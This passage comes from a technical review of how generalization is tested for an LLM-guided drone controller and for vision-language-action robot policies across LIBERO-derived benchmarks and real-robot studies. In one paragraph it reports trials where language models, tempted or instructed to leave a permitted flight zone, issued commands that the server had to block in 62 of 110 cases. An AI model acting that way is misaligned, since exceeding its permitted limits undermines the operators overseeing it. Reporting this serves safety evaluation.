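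The drone is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows a maneuver only if h falls no faster than αh, where α is a constant that the engineers choose. For a drone flying straight at the center of a stationary obstacle, this limits its speed to α(d² − r²)/(2d). With r = 1 km and α = 0.1 per second, the drone may approach at up to 75 m/s from 2 km away, but only 18 m/s from 1.2 km, and at 1 km it has to stop approaching.

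This formula does not depend on where the obstacles stood during training. If a sphere moves, the filter uses its new center, and if there are eight spheres, it checks eight conditions. This is sensible engineering, but it affects what the tests can show, because a new arrangement of spheres may be out of distribution for a learned policy but routine for the filter.

### Three tests of generalization

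In the base scenario, five spheres hang in fixed positions and the target drone tries to evade its pursuer. The developers trained the competing reinforcement-learning controllers in this scenario and built SAGE-LLM's knowledge base from it. They then tested all the systems, without further training, in three suites of changed scenes:

- **Moved obstacles:** the five spheres start in random positions.
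- **Changed number:** the scene has three or eight spheres.
- **New shape:** cylinders join the spheres. One of the illustrated runs has five cylinders of infinite height in fixed positions and no spheres.

The learned controllers trained on a single layout with five spheres, so none of these scenarios is a new sample from the training scenes. The moved spheres are outside the trained range of positions, but a drone flying around five spheres passes them at many distances and angles, so much of what it encounters from moment to moment will be familiar. The scenarios with three and eight spheres are both outside the trained range of obstacle counts. Eight is the harder test, since three is probably easier than five, just as a very wide gap between two pieces of furniture is easier for the living-room robot.

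The cylinders are the most interesting change because shape has no natural order, and Kirk and colleagues expect new values of such a variable to be the hardest. How hard they are for SAGE-LLM depends on the filter. For an infinitely tall cylinder, the filter can use the same formula and leave height out of the distance. If it treated the cylinder as a sphere of the same radius, it would let the drone fly into the parts above and below the sphere. A good result with cylinders therefore shows either that the planner avoided them without the filter's help or that someone gave the filter the right geometry.

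In all three suites, the right response is to keep a safe distance and fly around the obstacle. Testing a change in the relation between scene and action would require an obstacle that looks familiar but needs a different response. For example, a tethered balloon is roughly a sphere with a cable hanging beneath it. A filter that uses only the balloon's center and radius would permit the drone to pass underneath. A language model might infer that the cable is there, so this would be a much better test of what the model adds.

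SAGE-LLM also describes its system as a way to handle unknown obstacles and emergent threats, and one of its research questions is about sudden threats. The results do not support the claim about sudden threats, because none of the three suites includes a threat that appears mid-flight. Rearranging spheres does not test whether the language model can respond quickly enough for a fast drone to turn in time when an obstacle appears 500 m ahead.

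The developers plot success against safety for the three suites. With moved obstacles, SAGE-LLM did much better than the safety-trained controllers. It caught the target slightly less often than a pursuit controller with no safety training, but that controller was far more dangerous. With more obstacles, most of the safety-trained controllers' success rates fell sharply, while SAGE-LLM's stayed relatively high. With cylinders, SAGE-LLM kept a high safety rate. These results support the claim that the whole system copes with new arrangements of simple shapes, but they are much weaker evidence that the language model is the reason.

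### Safe steps and safe flights

A separate comparison, reported with exact figures, uses five spheres and an easier target that flies in a straight line at constant speed. DDPG, the pursuit controller, learned by trial and error without safety constraints. The punishment controller learned with a penalty for collisions, and the primal-dual controller learned under an explicit safety constraint. MSMAR-RL switches from pursuit to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger several steps ahead.

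| Controller | Caught target | Safe steps | Danger-free flights | Caught target without danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 92% | 90.57% | 52% | 44–52% |
| Punishment | 56% | 92.93% | 60% | 16–56% |
| Primal-dual | 60% | 97.52% | 48% | 8–48% |
| MSMAR-RL | 64% | 98.29% | 80% | 44–64% |
| SAGE-LLM | 90% | 99.73% | 92% | 82–90% |

The last column is calculated from the others. If 90% of flights catch the target and 92% are free of danger, then between 82% and 90% do both. This is the best result for SAGE-LLM. Its lowest possible rate of doing both is higher than the highest possible rate for MSMAR-RL.

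All the percentages for whole flights are even numbers, which suggests 50 flights per controller. With that many flights, the 95% interval for the share of danger-free flights would run from 81% to 97% for SAGE-LLM and from 67% to 89% for MSMAR-RL. The 12-point difference in danger-free flights could be due to chance, but the 26-point difference in catching the target is too large for that.

The two safety columns answer different questions. The share of safe steps is

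1 − dangerous steps / all steps,

while the share of danger-free flights counts a flight as a failure if it contains even one dangerous step. With 99.73% of steps safe, SAGE-LLM sounds nearly perfect, yet about one flight in twelve still involved danger.

The same share of safe steps can go with very different shares of safe flights. If every flight lasts 200 steps, a 0.27% rate of dangerous steps averages 0.54 per flight. If no flight has more than one dangerous step, only 46% of flights are free of danger. If the dangerous steps are all concentrated in a few flights, 99.7% of flights are safe. If each step carries the same independent risk, 0.9973²⁰⁰, or 58%, are safe. SAGE-LLM's actual share is 92%, which at 200 steps per flight means that its dangerous flights averaged about seven dangerous steps each. Someone deciding whether to let the drone fly needs the share of safe flights and some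 idea of how bad the dangerous ones were.

A flight that SAGE-LLM counts as dangerous may not have involved a crash. SAGE-LLM takes its measures from *MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, Zhao and Li, 2025), which describes a safety violation as a collision but sets the boundary of the unsafe region 1,000 m from an obstacle. If SAGE-LLM uses the same boundary, some of its dangerous flights came within 1,000 m of an obstacle without hitting it. A controller can also score well on the safe-step rate without completing its task. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a controller with a penalty for danger was safe in 100% of steps but never caught the target.

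Danger occurred in 8% of flights, although the developers state that the filter provides provable safety. A barrier function guarantees that a drone that starts in the safe region will stay there if the model of its motion is accurate, the drone can always carry out a permitted maneuver, and the check runs often enough. At least one of these assumptions probably failed in some flights, for example because a fast drone could not turn sharply enough. The proof is still useful, but it applies only to a drone that meets all three assumptions.

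### Learned controllers that knew one layout

The comparison on new layouts puts the learned controllers at a disadvantage. They trained with five spheres in one arrangement, and the CoinRun results show that policies trained on very few layouts generalize poorly to new ones. SAGE-LLM's filter uses a geometric rule that applies to any arrangement by construction, while the learned controllers had little opportunity to learn such a rule.

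MSMAR-RL is the clearest example because Zhao and colleagues originally trained it differently, starting with sparse obstacles and low speeds and gradually increasing obstacle density and speed. They also gave the network an input format that handles a varying number of obstacles, and tested it with randomly placed drones and obstacles. Some tests used cylinders to represent buildings. A version trained only on five fixed spheres is probably weaker on new layouts than the original.

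The choice is defensible because comparing a system that needs no retraining for a new scene with others that trained on the same single scene shows its practical benefit. But then the claim should be that SAGE-LLM needs less varied training data, which is weaker than the claim that learned controllers cannot generalize. Domain randomization is easy in a simulator, and any competent user building a learned controller for varied airspace would use it, so a fair comparison would train the learned controllers with it.

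### Twenty flights and no version without a language model

The developers also swapped the language model and removed parts of the system, using moved obstacles in each case. Removing parts gave these results:

| Filter | Retrieved knowledge | Caught target | Safe steps | Danger-free flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 99.68% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 99.05% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 97.12% | 45% |
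| No | No | 50% | 98.81% | 60% |

Every percentage for whole flights, here and in the comparison of language models, is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 flights per version. The full system's 85% would then be 17 of 20 flights, with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%.

The filter's benefit holds despite this uncertainty. When both versions use retrieved knowledge, turning the filter on raises the number of danger-free flights from 9 of 20 (45%) to 17 of 20 (85%). Retrieval appears to help the drone catch its target, with 16 successes instead of 11, but a difference that size could be chance in samples of 20. The developers point out that, without the filter, retrieval may have made the drone fly more dangerously.

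The version with a filter but no retrieved knowledge had about three times as many dangerous steps as the full system, but they occurred in 2 flights instead of 3. The developers credit it with a superior safe rate, which is true only when counting whole flights, and that difference is a single flight.

Because all four versions include the language model, the table can show what the filter and the retrieved knowledge add, but not what the language model contributes. The table lacks an obvious comparison, an ordinary pursuit controller with the same filter. DDPG already caught the target in 92% of flights in the easier comparison, and its weakness was danger, which the filter is meant to reduce. If DDPG with the filter had matched SAGE-LLM on new layouts, the language model would have been unnecessary for these tests.

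Swapping the language model gives some indirect evidence about whether the model helps. The drone caught its target in 80% of flights with Qwen-max and in 50% with the much smaller Qwen3-8b, a difference of only about 6 flights in 20. A weak model can evidently limit the system's performance, but this doesn't show that a strong model is better than none. The developers describe success rising with model size, but the trend isn't consistent, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 235-billion one by a single flight.

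The developers conclude from the same results that safety hardly depends on the language model, but twenty flights are too few to establish this. All six models were safe in 98.5% to 99.8% of steps, which seems to support the conclusion. However, 35% of flights with Qwen3-8b involved danger, compared with 15% with Qwen-max, though this difference may be due to chance.

SAGE-LLM's success rate fell from 90% in the first comparison to 80% in these later ones, and its share of danger-free flights fell from 92% to 85%. The target also changed from flying straight to dodging, so either the moved obstacles or the harder target could account for the drop.

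### How other controllers are tested

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, ran 1,010 simulated flights with DroneServer, a system that lets a language model fly a drone by calling functions such as "take off". They tested eleven models on two kinds of autopilot software and judged each flight from the drone's recorded data. Eight of the models passed at least 90% of six routine missions on one autopilot, and seven did on the other. They mainly varied the model and the autopilot rather than the airspace, so the flights are better evidence that the system works with many models than that it copes with new obstacles.

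Results depended heavily on the success criterion. One mission required the drone to hold its position for about ten seconds. When Ramos Silva and Burke also scored how long it held, only one model still reached 90% on the first autopilot and three on the second. A model that can direct a drone to the right place may be unable to keep time, which a looser criterion would not have revealed.

Ramos Silva and Burke also separated what the language model did from what the safeguards did. In 110 trials that tempted or instructed the model to leave a permitted zone, no drone left it. The models declined in 48 trials, and in the other 62 the server blocked their commands. Reporting only that no drone left the zone would have made the models look far more cautious than they were. A similar breakdown for SAGE-LLM would show how often the planner chose a safe maneuver itself and how often the filter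 had to intervene.

A script started one long mission without a language model, and the server completed the 37.8-minute flight despite a four-minute loss of connection. With a language model supervising, three of nine long missions passed. The missions may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is not clean, but it shows that a run without a model is practical and can make the model's results look weak.

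The study tested novelty on two real quadcopters, with a mission that was not among the earlier ones. Models from five providers each completed the mission on both aircraft, but it took twenty attempts to get a success from all ten combinations. The number of attempts is more informative to a buyer than the fact that all ten succeeded.

In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o controlled a ground robot searching a room for a red can. The model received a camera image, a map from a laser scanner and an instruction, and replied with commands to move, turn or stop. Before each move, a rule compared the intended distance with the scanner's readings around the robot's heading. For example, if the nearest surface is 1.2 m away and the required margin is 0.5 m, the rule allows a move of up to 0.7 m.

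This filter uses measured distances, whereas SAGE-LLM's uses known centers and radii. The scanner records a chair, a box or a dog as distances, so an object with a new shape needs no new formula. The scanner can still miss objects below its beam, and a move that was safe when the rule checked it may become unsafe if the dog walks into the robot's path. A test with new layouts is more informative here because it includes the robot's sensors, but a good result would again be partly due to a rule that contains no language model.

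In *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues report that their framework for directing drone swarms succeeded in 94% of cases, as often as expert operators working by hand. A language model directing the drones without the framework succeeded in 11%, which shows that much of the ability came from the structure around the model. Since the experts did equally well by hand, the argument for using the language model is that it reduces the operator's workload, which Ji and colleagues also measured. The results are not evidence that the swarm can search places where an expert would fail.

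### An experiment that would test the claim

SAGE-LLM's developers could test its claim convincingly with the tools they already have. The learned controllers would train on thousands of random layouts that vary the number, size and position of the spheres over a stated range. The knowledge base would come from the same range. Each system would then fly the same new layouts, so that none gets an easier set, as Zhao and colleagues arranged by reusing random seeds.

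The test scenes would include new samples from that range as a check, then scenes with more obstacles than any in training, and then scenes with changes that alter the right maneuver. Obstacles could appear mid-flight at various distances or move across the drone's path, and some could be balloons with cables. The developers would have to keep at least one such threat out of both the development process and the knowledge base. They should also confirm that every scene has a safe maneuver, since no controller could avoid a threat that appears too close.

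The most important comparison is between the full system and an ordinary pursuit controller with the same filter. If they do equally well on moved spheres, the filter explains that success. If the full system then does better with balloons or sudden threats, the developers would have good evidence for their claim. Testing a version where the language model still plans but receives irrelevant knowledge would help separate the value of the retrieved advice from that of the model.

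Twenty flights per version would not be enough. Each system needs about 130 independent flights to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 92% and 80% danger-free flights. A system would need about 300 flights, with none dangerous, to show with 95% confidence that danger occurs in fewer than 1% of flights from the tested range. The main result should be the share of flights in which the drone caught its target without danger, reported separately for each kind of change, along with how often the filter overrode the language model.

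## Benchmarks that perturb familiar tasks

In the drone study, the learned controllers were trained on one layout and tested on others. In the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, by contrast, the test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes, so researchers have built stricter tests on top of it. They change something in tasks that a policy already does well and measure how far its success rate falls.

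### What a LIBERO score measures

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created the 130 simulated robot-arm tasks in *LIBERO* to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should use old skills for new tasks without forgetting them. One task, for example, is to open a drawer and put a bowl in it. They recorded 50 human demonstrations per task. A trial succeeds when the simulator finds that all the goal conditions hold, such as that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it.

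VLA papers use LIBERO differently. They usually train a policy on 40 of the tasks and test it on the same 40, which form four suites of ten:

- **Spatial:** the robot has to choose between two identical bowls by their location.
- **Object:** each task has a different object to pick up.
- **Goal:** ten different goals share one set of objects in fixed positions.
- **Long:** each task has several steps.

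Every task has 50 starting arrangements, so a full test takes 2,000 trials.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task has the same instruction, background, objects and success condition as its training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, usually by too little to see. A score of 99% from 2,000 trials is precise, with a 95% interval from 98.5% to 99.4%, but applies only to the 40 tasks tested, in scenes familiar from training.

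In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) measured how little a policy needs to score well. Their smallest successful policy has 540,000 parameters, no language encoder and no pretraining on web images or text. It receives a task number instead of an instruction, and it succeeded in 95.05% of trials. π0.5, the successor to π0, has more than 7,000 times as many parameters and a reported success rate of 97.5%. Shuffling the task numbers given to a slightly larger version of the small policy, without changing its weights, reduced its success rate from 96.75% to 6.5%. The number selected one of 40 memorized tasks. Liu and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2023, when labels such as "Task 5" worked as well as task descriptions.

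Small differences near the top of the scale mean even less. Sendai and colleagues trained one policy three times with different random seeds and got scores between 94.60% and 96.75%, so a one-point lead in a results table may be due to chance.

### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO-PRO (Zhou et al.) modifies the LIBERO benchmark by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the background and lighting. The paper tests π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Policies that had scored over 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% under some of these changes.

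The collapse came mainly from changes in position and task, which alter the correct movement (behavioral changes, in the ★-Gen taxonomy). Changes to an object's appearance or the instruction's wording often reduced success less. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the goal suite after the objects moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%. A robot that replays recorded movements would show a similar pattern. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

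They also replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the dressing. This shows that the words had little influence in that scene, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a valid new instruction. The training data contained no meaningless instructions, so the policy could not have learned to stay still in response to one.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a more informative test, which changed the instruction to name another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm typically fetched the original object.

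The paper's main benchmark contains 10,030 variants of the 40 tasks, created through seven types of change. The table shows success rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, the improved version of OpenVLA.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% |
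| Added or moved objects | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Blur, fog and other image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Background textures | 81.4% | 93.3% |
| All variants | 53.6% | 69.6% |

Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most of their baseline models solved, so the benchmark is somewhat harder than a random sample of the same changes. The filtering seems to have a modest effect on these figures. For example, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% on camera changes before filtering.

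The wrist camera explains part of the pattern. The camera changes affect only the external camera, and OpenVLA-OFT also uses images from a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4% of the variants with a changed viewpoint.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions. On the object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. But with reworded instructions, it scored 99.0% on the object suite and only 53.2% on the goal suite. The ten tasks in the goal suite share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the user wants. The lower score suggests that the model does use the instruction when the image doesn't identify the task, but handles unfamiliar wording poorly.

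Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the model ABot-M0 scored 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, compared with 96.75% on LIBERO. But a policy can get a middling score without a language model. The smallest policy from *MINERVA* succeeded in 46.7% of a sample of the variants, while the three-billion-parameter VLA Nora scored 39.0% on the full set. The comparison favors the small policy because Sendai and colleagues gave it the correct task number for every reworded instruction. When the lighting changed, the small policy's success rate was only 1.1%.

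### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

As *APT* notes, LIBERO-Plus never changes what the robot has to achieve, so it cannot test new tasks. LIBERO-PRO includes a small example of such a test, in which a policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when a single instruction combined the two.

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* makes this kind of test systematic with its benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, which separates in-distribution tests from new combinations of familiar elements and from shifts to a new domain. The best model, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. The lower score shows that new combinations of familiar elements can still be very hard, even if they are easier than values outside the trained range, as Kirk and colleagues expected.

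Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, built 270 new scenarios in the LIBERO simulator, 45 for each of six abilities:

- visual perception
- understanding instructions
- common sense and world knowledge
- spatial reasoning
- choosing actions
- combining several skills

The reference distribution is LIBERO's training data, which all 12 tested models shared. The in-distribution scenarios are new but keep to the task structures, layout rules and value ranges that LIBERO covers. The OOD scenarios introduce object categories, layouts, forms of instruction or task structures that LIBERO lacks.

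The 12 models averaged 32.9% in-distribution and 7.2% out-of-distribution (OOD). Much of the OOD average comes from π0.5, which scored 45.5%; the other 11 averaged 3.7%. Nine models never succeeded on the OOD scenarios that required several skills. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported LIBERO score of 99.1%, scored 12.3% in-distribution and 0.9% OOD.

The low in-distribution average may be the more surprising result, because these scenarios are supposed to resemble the training data. The policies may have learned the 40 tasks but little about the range those tasks came from, much like the CoinRun agents that trained on 100 levels. But the researchers inferred that range from the 40 tasks partly by judgment. A stricter scheme that compared each scenario with the nearest demonstration would probably class many of them as OOD.

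Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5's varied training data may explain its lead, so some of the OOD scenarios may have been closer to its training data than to the other models'.

MESA, the benchmark from *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics*, comes with its own training set of 7,000 demonstrations across 70 tasks. It has one in-distribution suite and four suites with a shift. π0.5 again had the best average:

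| Suite | π0.5 completed the task | π0.5 followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 62.8% | 87.6% |
| New positions | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| New objects of a familiar type | 55.4% | 76.9% |
| New combinations of subtasks | 46.7% | 81.5% |
| New types of object | 26.4% | 44.1% |

Comparing average results on "familiar" and "new" tasks can mislead unless the tasks match. In the first two rows, π0.5 does better when objects are in new positions, but the suites contain different tasks, and those in the second may be easier. MESA therefore pairs some shifted tasks with in-distribution counterparts, and on these pairs the policies generally did worse after the shift.

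The last column helps locate the failures. With new combinations, π0.5 usually followed the instruction but often failed to finish the task. With new types of object, it followed the instruction less than half the time, which means many attempts went wrong before grasp quality mattered.

### When each change passes alone and the pair fails

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a real kitchen may have a bumped camera and a worn arm at once. If the household robot's gripper opens to 90 mm and the cup is 70 mm wide, the robot can miss the center by up to 10 mm on either side. If errors from the camera and the arm simply add up, their total must stay within that 10 mm.

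| Camera error | Arm error | Camera alone | Arm alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm left | 7 mm left | Succeeds | Succeeds | 13 mm left, fails |
| 14 mm left | 7 mm right | Fails | Succeeds | 7 mm left, succeeds |

In the first row, the robot passes both single tests but hits the cup when the errors combine. In the second row, one error partly cancels the other, so a trial that would have failed succeeds.

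Fei and colleagues measured success under two changes at once. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of trials with a changed camera and 85.75% with a new background. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed in about 49% of trials with both changes (0.573 × 0.8575), but it succeeded in 37.7%. In all 15 pairs they tested, the success rate was 2 to 11 percentage points below the product of the two single-change rates.

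Such averages cannot show which trials changed from success to failure. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) therefore uses matched trials. It fixes the task, starting arrangement and set of perturbations in each of 400 test cases. It then runs every case with six changes applied separately (camera, lighting, starting pose, image noise, errors in the arm's movements, and wording), and again with all six together.

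At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six single tests but failed the combined one in 54 of the 400 cases. In 55 others, it failed at least one single test but passed the combined one. These groups nearly cancel out, so it passed the combined test in only one more case than it passed all six single tests. At mild severity, VLA-JEPA, another VLA, failed the combined test in 52 cases, and in 39 of those it had passed all six single tests.

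Chance could produce some of these reversals. A policy with a 95% chance of success in every trial, whatever the perturbation, would fail at least one of six single tests and still pass the combined test in 25% of cases, even though the perturbations do not interact. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies that choose actions partly at random and found similar rates, but chance alone would also produce similar rates both times. The results for OpenVLA-OFT are firmer because it does not choose actions at random. Even so, a test that applies all six changes at once does not show which pair or trio caused a failure.

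VLA-GAUGE also tests combinations of perturbations to visual information, spatial structure and control of the arm. Its R-Score is roughly the percentage of its unperturbed performance that a model keeps. The 12 models averaged 16.5 when all the perturbations came from one of these categories, 8.5 with two categories and 2.9 with three.

Either the variety of the perturbations or their number could explain the fall equally well, since the three combinations contain two, four and eight of them. Xiao and colleagues also chose the settings and combinations largely for the harm they did to two reference models, so the results describe a stress test and are a poor estimate of how often a robot would fail in ordinary use. Scores also depend on the combination. X-VLA did best on the first, with 52.4, but scored only 3.5 on the second.

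### Objections to these tests

One objection is that the results provide little evidence about the models before fine-tuning. π0.5 learned from varied robot data before its developers fine-tuned it on LIBERO's few scenes, and this narrow fine-tuning may have damaged abilities the original model had. INT-ACT, the benchmark from Fang and colleagues, raises the same issue with a different fine-tuning dataset.

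Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, however, since π0 and π0.5 were both fine-tuned on LIBERO and performed very differently after objects were moved. The objection also doesn't remove the problem for buyers, because a company that fine-tunes a model on demonstrations from its own kitchen could narrow it in the same way.

Critics can also call some perturbations arbitrary. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera to as much as twice its original distance and swings it by 15° to 75° around the scene. A camera bolted to a robot's head is unlikely to move that far, though robot arms routinely start from different poses. Xiao and colleagues used only types of perturbation that at least two earlier studies had reported, and checked that each task remained feasible. This excludes impossible tasks, but some of the remaining perturbations may still be unlikely in practice. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) more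 closely imitates some real equipment faults by disrupting what the robot sees during execution, for example with outdated camera images.

Overall averages, such as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%, depend on how many variants of each type the designers included. For a workshop where the light changes but the camera and starting pose are fixed, the model's 88.7% under lighting changes is more relevant than its average. If the robot arm starts from many poses, the 31.9% under changes in starting pose is more relevant.

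The most serious objection is that developers can train on the perturbations, which makes the test in-distribution. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in perturbed scenes, and its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The model mostly learned to handle the types of change it had practiced. Its score with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the training views differed from the test views by 5°. Its score with changed starting poses, which the extra data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

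The extra training is useful because it helps a robot tolerate a moved camera, but a score measured afterward is not comparable to a zero-shot score. *StairVLA* (2026) makes the distinction clear by reporting LIBERO-Plus results both before and after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set.

VLA-GAUGE reports the largest gain of this kind. Xiao and colleagues collected 27 scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every initial trial. They used 21 for training, added 83 variants aimed at the weaknesses they had found, and fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per scenario. The model's score on the other six scenarios rose by 72.4 points.

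The researchers answer the charge of training on the test by noting that the six held-out scenarios share no task or scene configuration with the training scenarios. They also used new starting states and random seeds for the final test. This is a good reply to the suspicion that π0.5 memorized the answers. But the test is less new than it was before, because the held-out scenarios came from the same design process as the training scenarios and the researchers had aimed the extra data at the same weaknesses. It is now closer to the CoinRun test on unseen levels from a familiar generator. With only six scenarios, each one can move the average by up to 17 points.

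Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on combined perturbations. Training on one combination of four changes raised π0.5's score under that combination by 31.8 points in 11 held-out scenarios. Training on LIBERO-Plus data with single changes raised it by only 10.9 points, even though that data included more demonstrations. This is good evidence that training on a combination helps in new scenarios, but it does not show whether π0.5 would handle a combination absent from its training.

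### Do simulated scores predict real robots?

All the scores so far come from simulation. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, which simulates setups that laboratories already used for real trials. They matched the appearance of each scene and the arm's response to commands, then ran the same policies in simulation and on the real robots. Success in simulation correlated strongly with success on the real robots. This supports using careful copies of particular setups to predict real performance, but the result may not hold for LIBERO's invented kitchens.

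Without using a matching copy, MESA's developers checked its results against ratings from RoboArena, a crowdsourced platform where people compare policies without knowing which is which. The two-armed version of MESA ranked five policies in the same order as RoboArena. The single-arm version had results for four of those policies, and its ranking differed only in the order of one neighboring pair.

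The sizes of the differences agree less well. In simulation, π0.5 completed 52.0% of single-arm tasks on average, compared with 35.3% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Their RoboArena ratings of 1594 and 1564 imply that people would prefer π0.5 in only about 54% of direct comparisons. These results are compatible because preferences and success rates are different measures, but a large lead in simulation may correspond to a small one in practice.

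*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) replaces the hand-built simulator with a video model. The team adapted Google's Veo to generate what the robot's cameras would show after each action. They edited images of real scenes to add new objects, backgrounds and distracting items, then ran the policies in the generated video. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks with a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted the policies' relative performance in both familiar and OOD conditions, and which kinds of change lowered performance most.

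This is stronger evidence than a comparison on familiar scenes alone, because the real trials included the shifts that the simulator was meant to predict. But it covers only one developer's policies on one type of robot, and a video model may be least reliable for events that are rare in its training data, such as a cup cracking in the gripper.

Predicting the order of policies is easier than predicting their failure rates. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of real trials, a simulator that gives them 45%, 40% and 30% ranks them correctly. That is enough for a developer choosing which version to keep. Someone deciding whether the best version is safe enough to use near people needs to know whether it fails in 10% of trials or 55%, so the simulator's success rates have to match those of real trials under the same kind of distribution shift.

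## Held-out objects, instructions and tasks on real robots

Trials on a real robot don't depend on a simulator's success rates carrying over, but it is often harder to tell what in them is new to the model. Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO were all trained on the same 40 tasks, whereas the largest real-robot models are trained on so many recordings that even their developers cannot be sure what the recordings contain.

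### A banana instead of a brush

Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a demonstration of GEN-1.5, a robot model from the company Generalist. Researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

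Nobody had taught the robot to sweep with a banana or a dustpan, but its pretraining data may have included them. Generalist's previous model had learned from more than 500,000 hours of data, and people often use dustpans. The banana is therefore better evidence of generalization than the dustpan. Generalist is fairly open about this possible overlap. GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining, and the company compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

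Other real-robot papers call a task new if it does not appear in a few demonstrations recorded in the test scene, or in the data from one robot. Sometimes "unseen" means only that nobody deliberately collected data for the task.

### Four tasks at a sink

The ★-Gen study uses the narrowest of these references. Gao and colleagues rebuilt a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot-arm demonstrations, and chose four base tasks. They tried the publicly released OpenVLA on these tasks before recording any demonstrations of their own.

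| Base task | Closest match in Bridge V2 | Released OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Put carrot on plate | Same instruction and a similar carrot, in other positions | Fairly reliable |
| Put knife on plate | Similar instructions and positions | Fairly reliable |
| Flip pot upright | Same instruction, but a metal pot instead of a plastic one | Rarely succeeded |
| Put plate in sink | A similar instruction at a slightly different sink | Never succeeded |

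All four tasks differed in some respect from those in Bridge V2. Having the exact instruction in the data was a poor predictor of success. OpenVLA usually succeeded at the knife task, whose instruction was not in the data, but not at the pot task, even though the data included its instruction.

The researchers then recorded demonstrations in the test scene, 10 for each of the first two tasks and 50 for each of the other two, and trained the models on these together with Bridge V2. This made all four tasks in-distribution, and a perturbation counted as new if it departed from the recorded demonstrations. Gao and colleagues used their own demonstrations as the reference because nobody can exactly reproduce a scene from someone else's dataset, and each accidental difference would be an extra perturbation. During testing, they compared live camera images with the demonstrations and corrected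 the scene when it had drifted.

The evaluation included 55 perturbations, covering 13 of the taxonomy's 22 axes, and four base tasks. OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and an independent reimplementation of π0 each completed five trials in each of these 59 conditions, for a total of 885 trials. All three models struggled on most axes, though π0 generally did best.

The three models were mostly weak on semantic changes, where only the instruction differs. One instruction asked for "the object that is the same color as a basketball", meaning the carrot, and another misspelled "knife" as "knif". Each starting scene belonged to two base tasks, so the robot could not tell from the image alone which task to do. All three models are built on language models, which learn about basketballs and typing errors from web text, but evidently little of this knowledge influenced the robot's movements. A larger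 language model helped only modestly in the study's comparisons of model designs. Gao and colleagues suggest that better language labels on the robot data might help more.

The researchers had adjusted the scene until the released OpenVLA did reasonably well on the carrot and knife tasks, so an unfairly difficult setting does not explain these results. They expected much weaker generalization in scenes less similar to Bridge V2.

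Five trials are too few to show much about any single perturbation, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a long-run success rate of 57%. The results by axis are more reliable because each model has about 20 trials per axis. But results on one semantic axis poorly predict results on the others. Across models, the correlation between semantic axes averaged −0.07, compared with 0.84 between visual axes. These correlations are rough because they cover so few models, but they are a reason not to treat success with one kind of rewording as evidence that a robot understands instructions in general.

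A second ★-Gen study suggests that VLAs can cope with instructions translated into another language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device did so, while a reimplemented π0 and a policy without a VLA's web pretraining failed almost entirely. The study used two-armed ALOHA 2 robots, thousands of hours of private robot data, 17 base tasks and 68 perturbations, but it ran only 390 trials across the three models, or fewer than two per condition on average.

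### Gemini Robotics, category by category

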